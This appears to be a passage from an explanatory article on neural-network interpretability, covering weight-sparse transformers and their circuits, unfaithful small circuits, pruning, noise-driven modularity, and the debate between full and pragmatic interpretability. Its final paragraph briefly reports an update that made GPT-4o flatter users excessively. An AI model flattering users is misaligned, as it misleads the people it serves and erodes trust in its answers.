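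Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar idea on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with very few connections can't easily share a concept with many other units, so this training tends to keep concepts separate.

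The team chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one while everything else stayed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit had just 12 nodes (units or channels that carry information) and 9 connections, and worked like this:

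1. One unit detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.
3. That value raises the score of the matching quotation mark.

Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model had to close a simple list with one bracket and a list inside another list with two. It measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is below that threshold, so the model would mistake the nested list for a simple one. The team therefore expected the model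 to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models with similar abilities failed in the same way.

Weight-sparse models have produced some of the clearest explanations of circuits in a trained transformer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

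They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra networks that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests used a model with only four layers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

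### Small circuits that mislead

A circuit can be small and readable without being what the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained new weight-sparse models and also found that they usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones. Drori then searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, which the model had no reason to do. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed a circuit of only about 10 nodes, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the arbitrary task correctly over 95% of the time.

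In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right answer depends on Leo's gender, but choosing the opposite of Mia's gender also works here. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders, then tested them on sentences where both had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on the second person's gender. Drori attributes the failure to the method of finding circuits, not to sparse training itself, and notes that switching parts off completely, instead of holding them at their average as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the problem worse.

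Removing weights after training doesn't seem to bring the same benefits as sparse training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image transformer and then retrained it to recover some of its accuracy. A measure of how modular its wiring was rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. But the circuits for recognising particular kinds of object did not get smaller or overlap less. On average they used 15% of the nodes in the original network, and slightly more after the removal.

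### Adding noise to encourage modules

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes a way to produce modular wiring without choosing the modules' locations in advance. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units and were trained to compute four functions, each using one of four inputs. With ordinary training, they mixed the inputs together and separated them again later. They developed four separate channels when trained with random noise that was larger in more active units. Noise of the same size in every unit did not have this effect.

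Noise makes mixing harmful because it prevents signals from cancelling exactly. Suppose one unit adds 5 from an irrelevant input and another subtracts it. Without noise, the result is zero. If each signal has random errors of about 10%, or 0.5, the leftover error is typically about √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7. A network that never brings in the irrelevant input avoids this error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the noise didn't produce modules in a purely linear network, where units just add up their inputs.

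Qian and colleagues could replace the noise with a penalty on strong outgoing connections from active units, which avoids some of the disruption that noise causes in training. But the amount of data needed to discover the modules grows exponentially with the number of separate functions. By their rough formula, a task with D functions needs about D × m^D examples, where m is the number of examples needed for one function. If m is 10, four functions need about 40,000 examples and eight need about 800 million.

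The team also designed the task to divide perfectly into four parts. The experiment shows that training can find modules when a task has them, but it can't show whether predicting text is that kind of task. If it isn't, forcing a language model to be modular might make its predictions worse.

### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether full understanding is worth aiming for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argues that it is. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling whether it will work on future AI systems.

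Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. The plan is to make progress on weaker tests and gradually replace them with stricter ones. A fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would be one milestone. Gao expects it to teach researchers a lot about how to do the same for GPT-2.

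Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up this aim for now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would be a real help alongside other safety methods. That would still miss about a fifth of the concepts, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

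The argument that large networks are impossible to understand is a much bigger problem for Gao's aim than for Nanda's. A researcher who wants to detect one concept doesn't need a short description of the whole network. But partial understanding can't rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. In the same interview, Nanda said he doesn't see a realistic way for interpretability to provide such strong guarantees.

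Choosing only problems with a measurable payoff also has a drawback, because the payoff can be hard to foresee. A reader commenting on the DeepMind team's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Potts, though, could not find a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without finding the circuit responsible. For now, Potts would rely mainly on testing behaviour, while investing in interpretability for when those tests are no longer enough.
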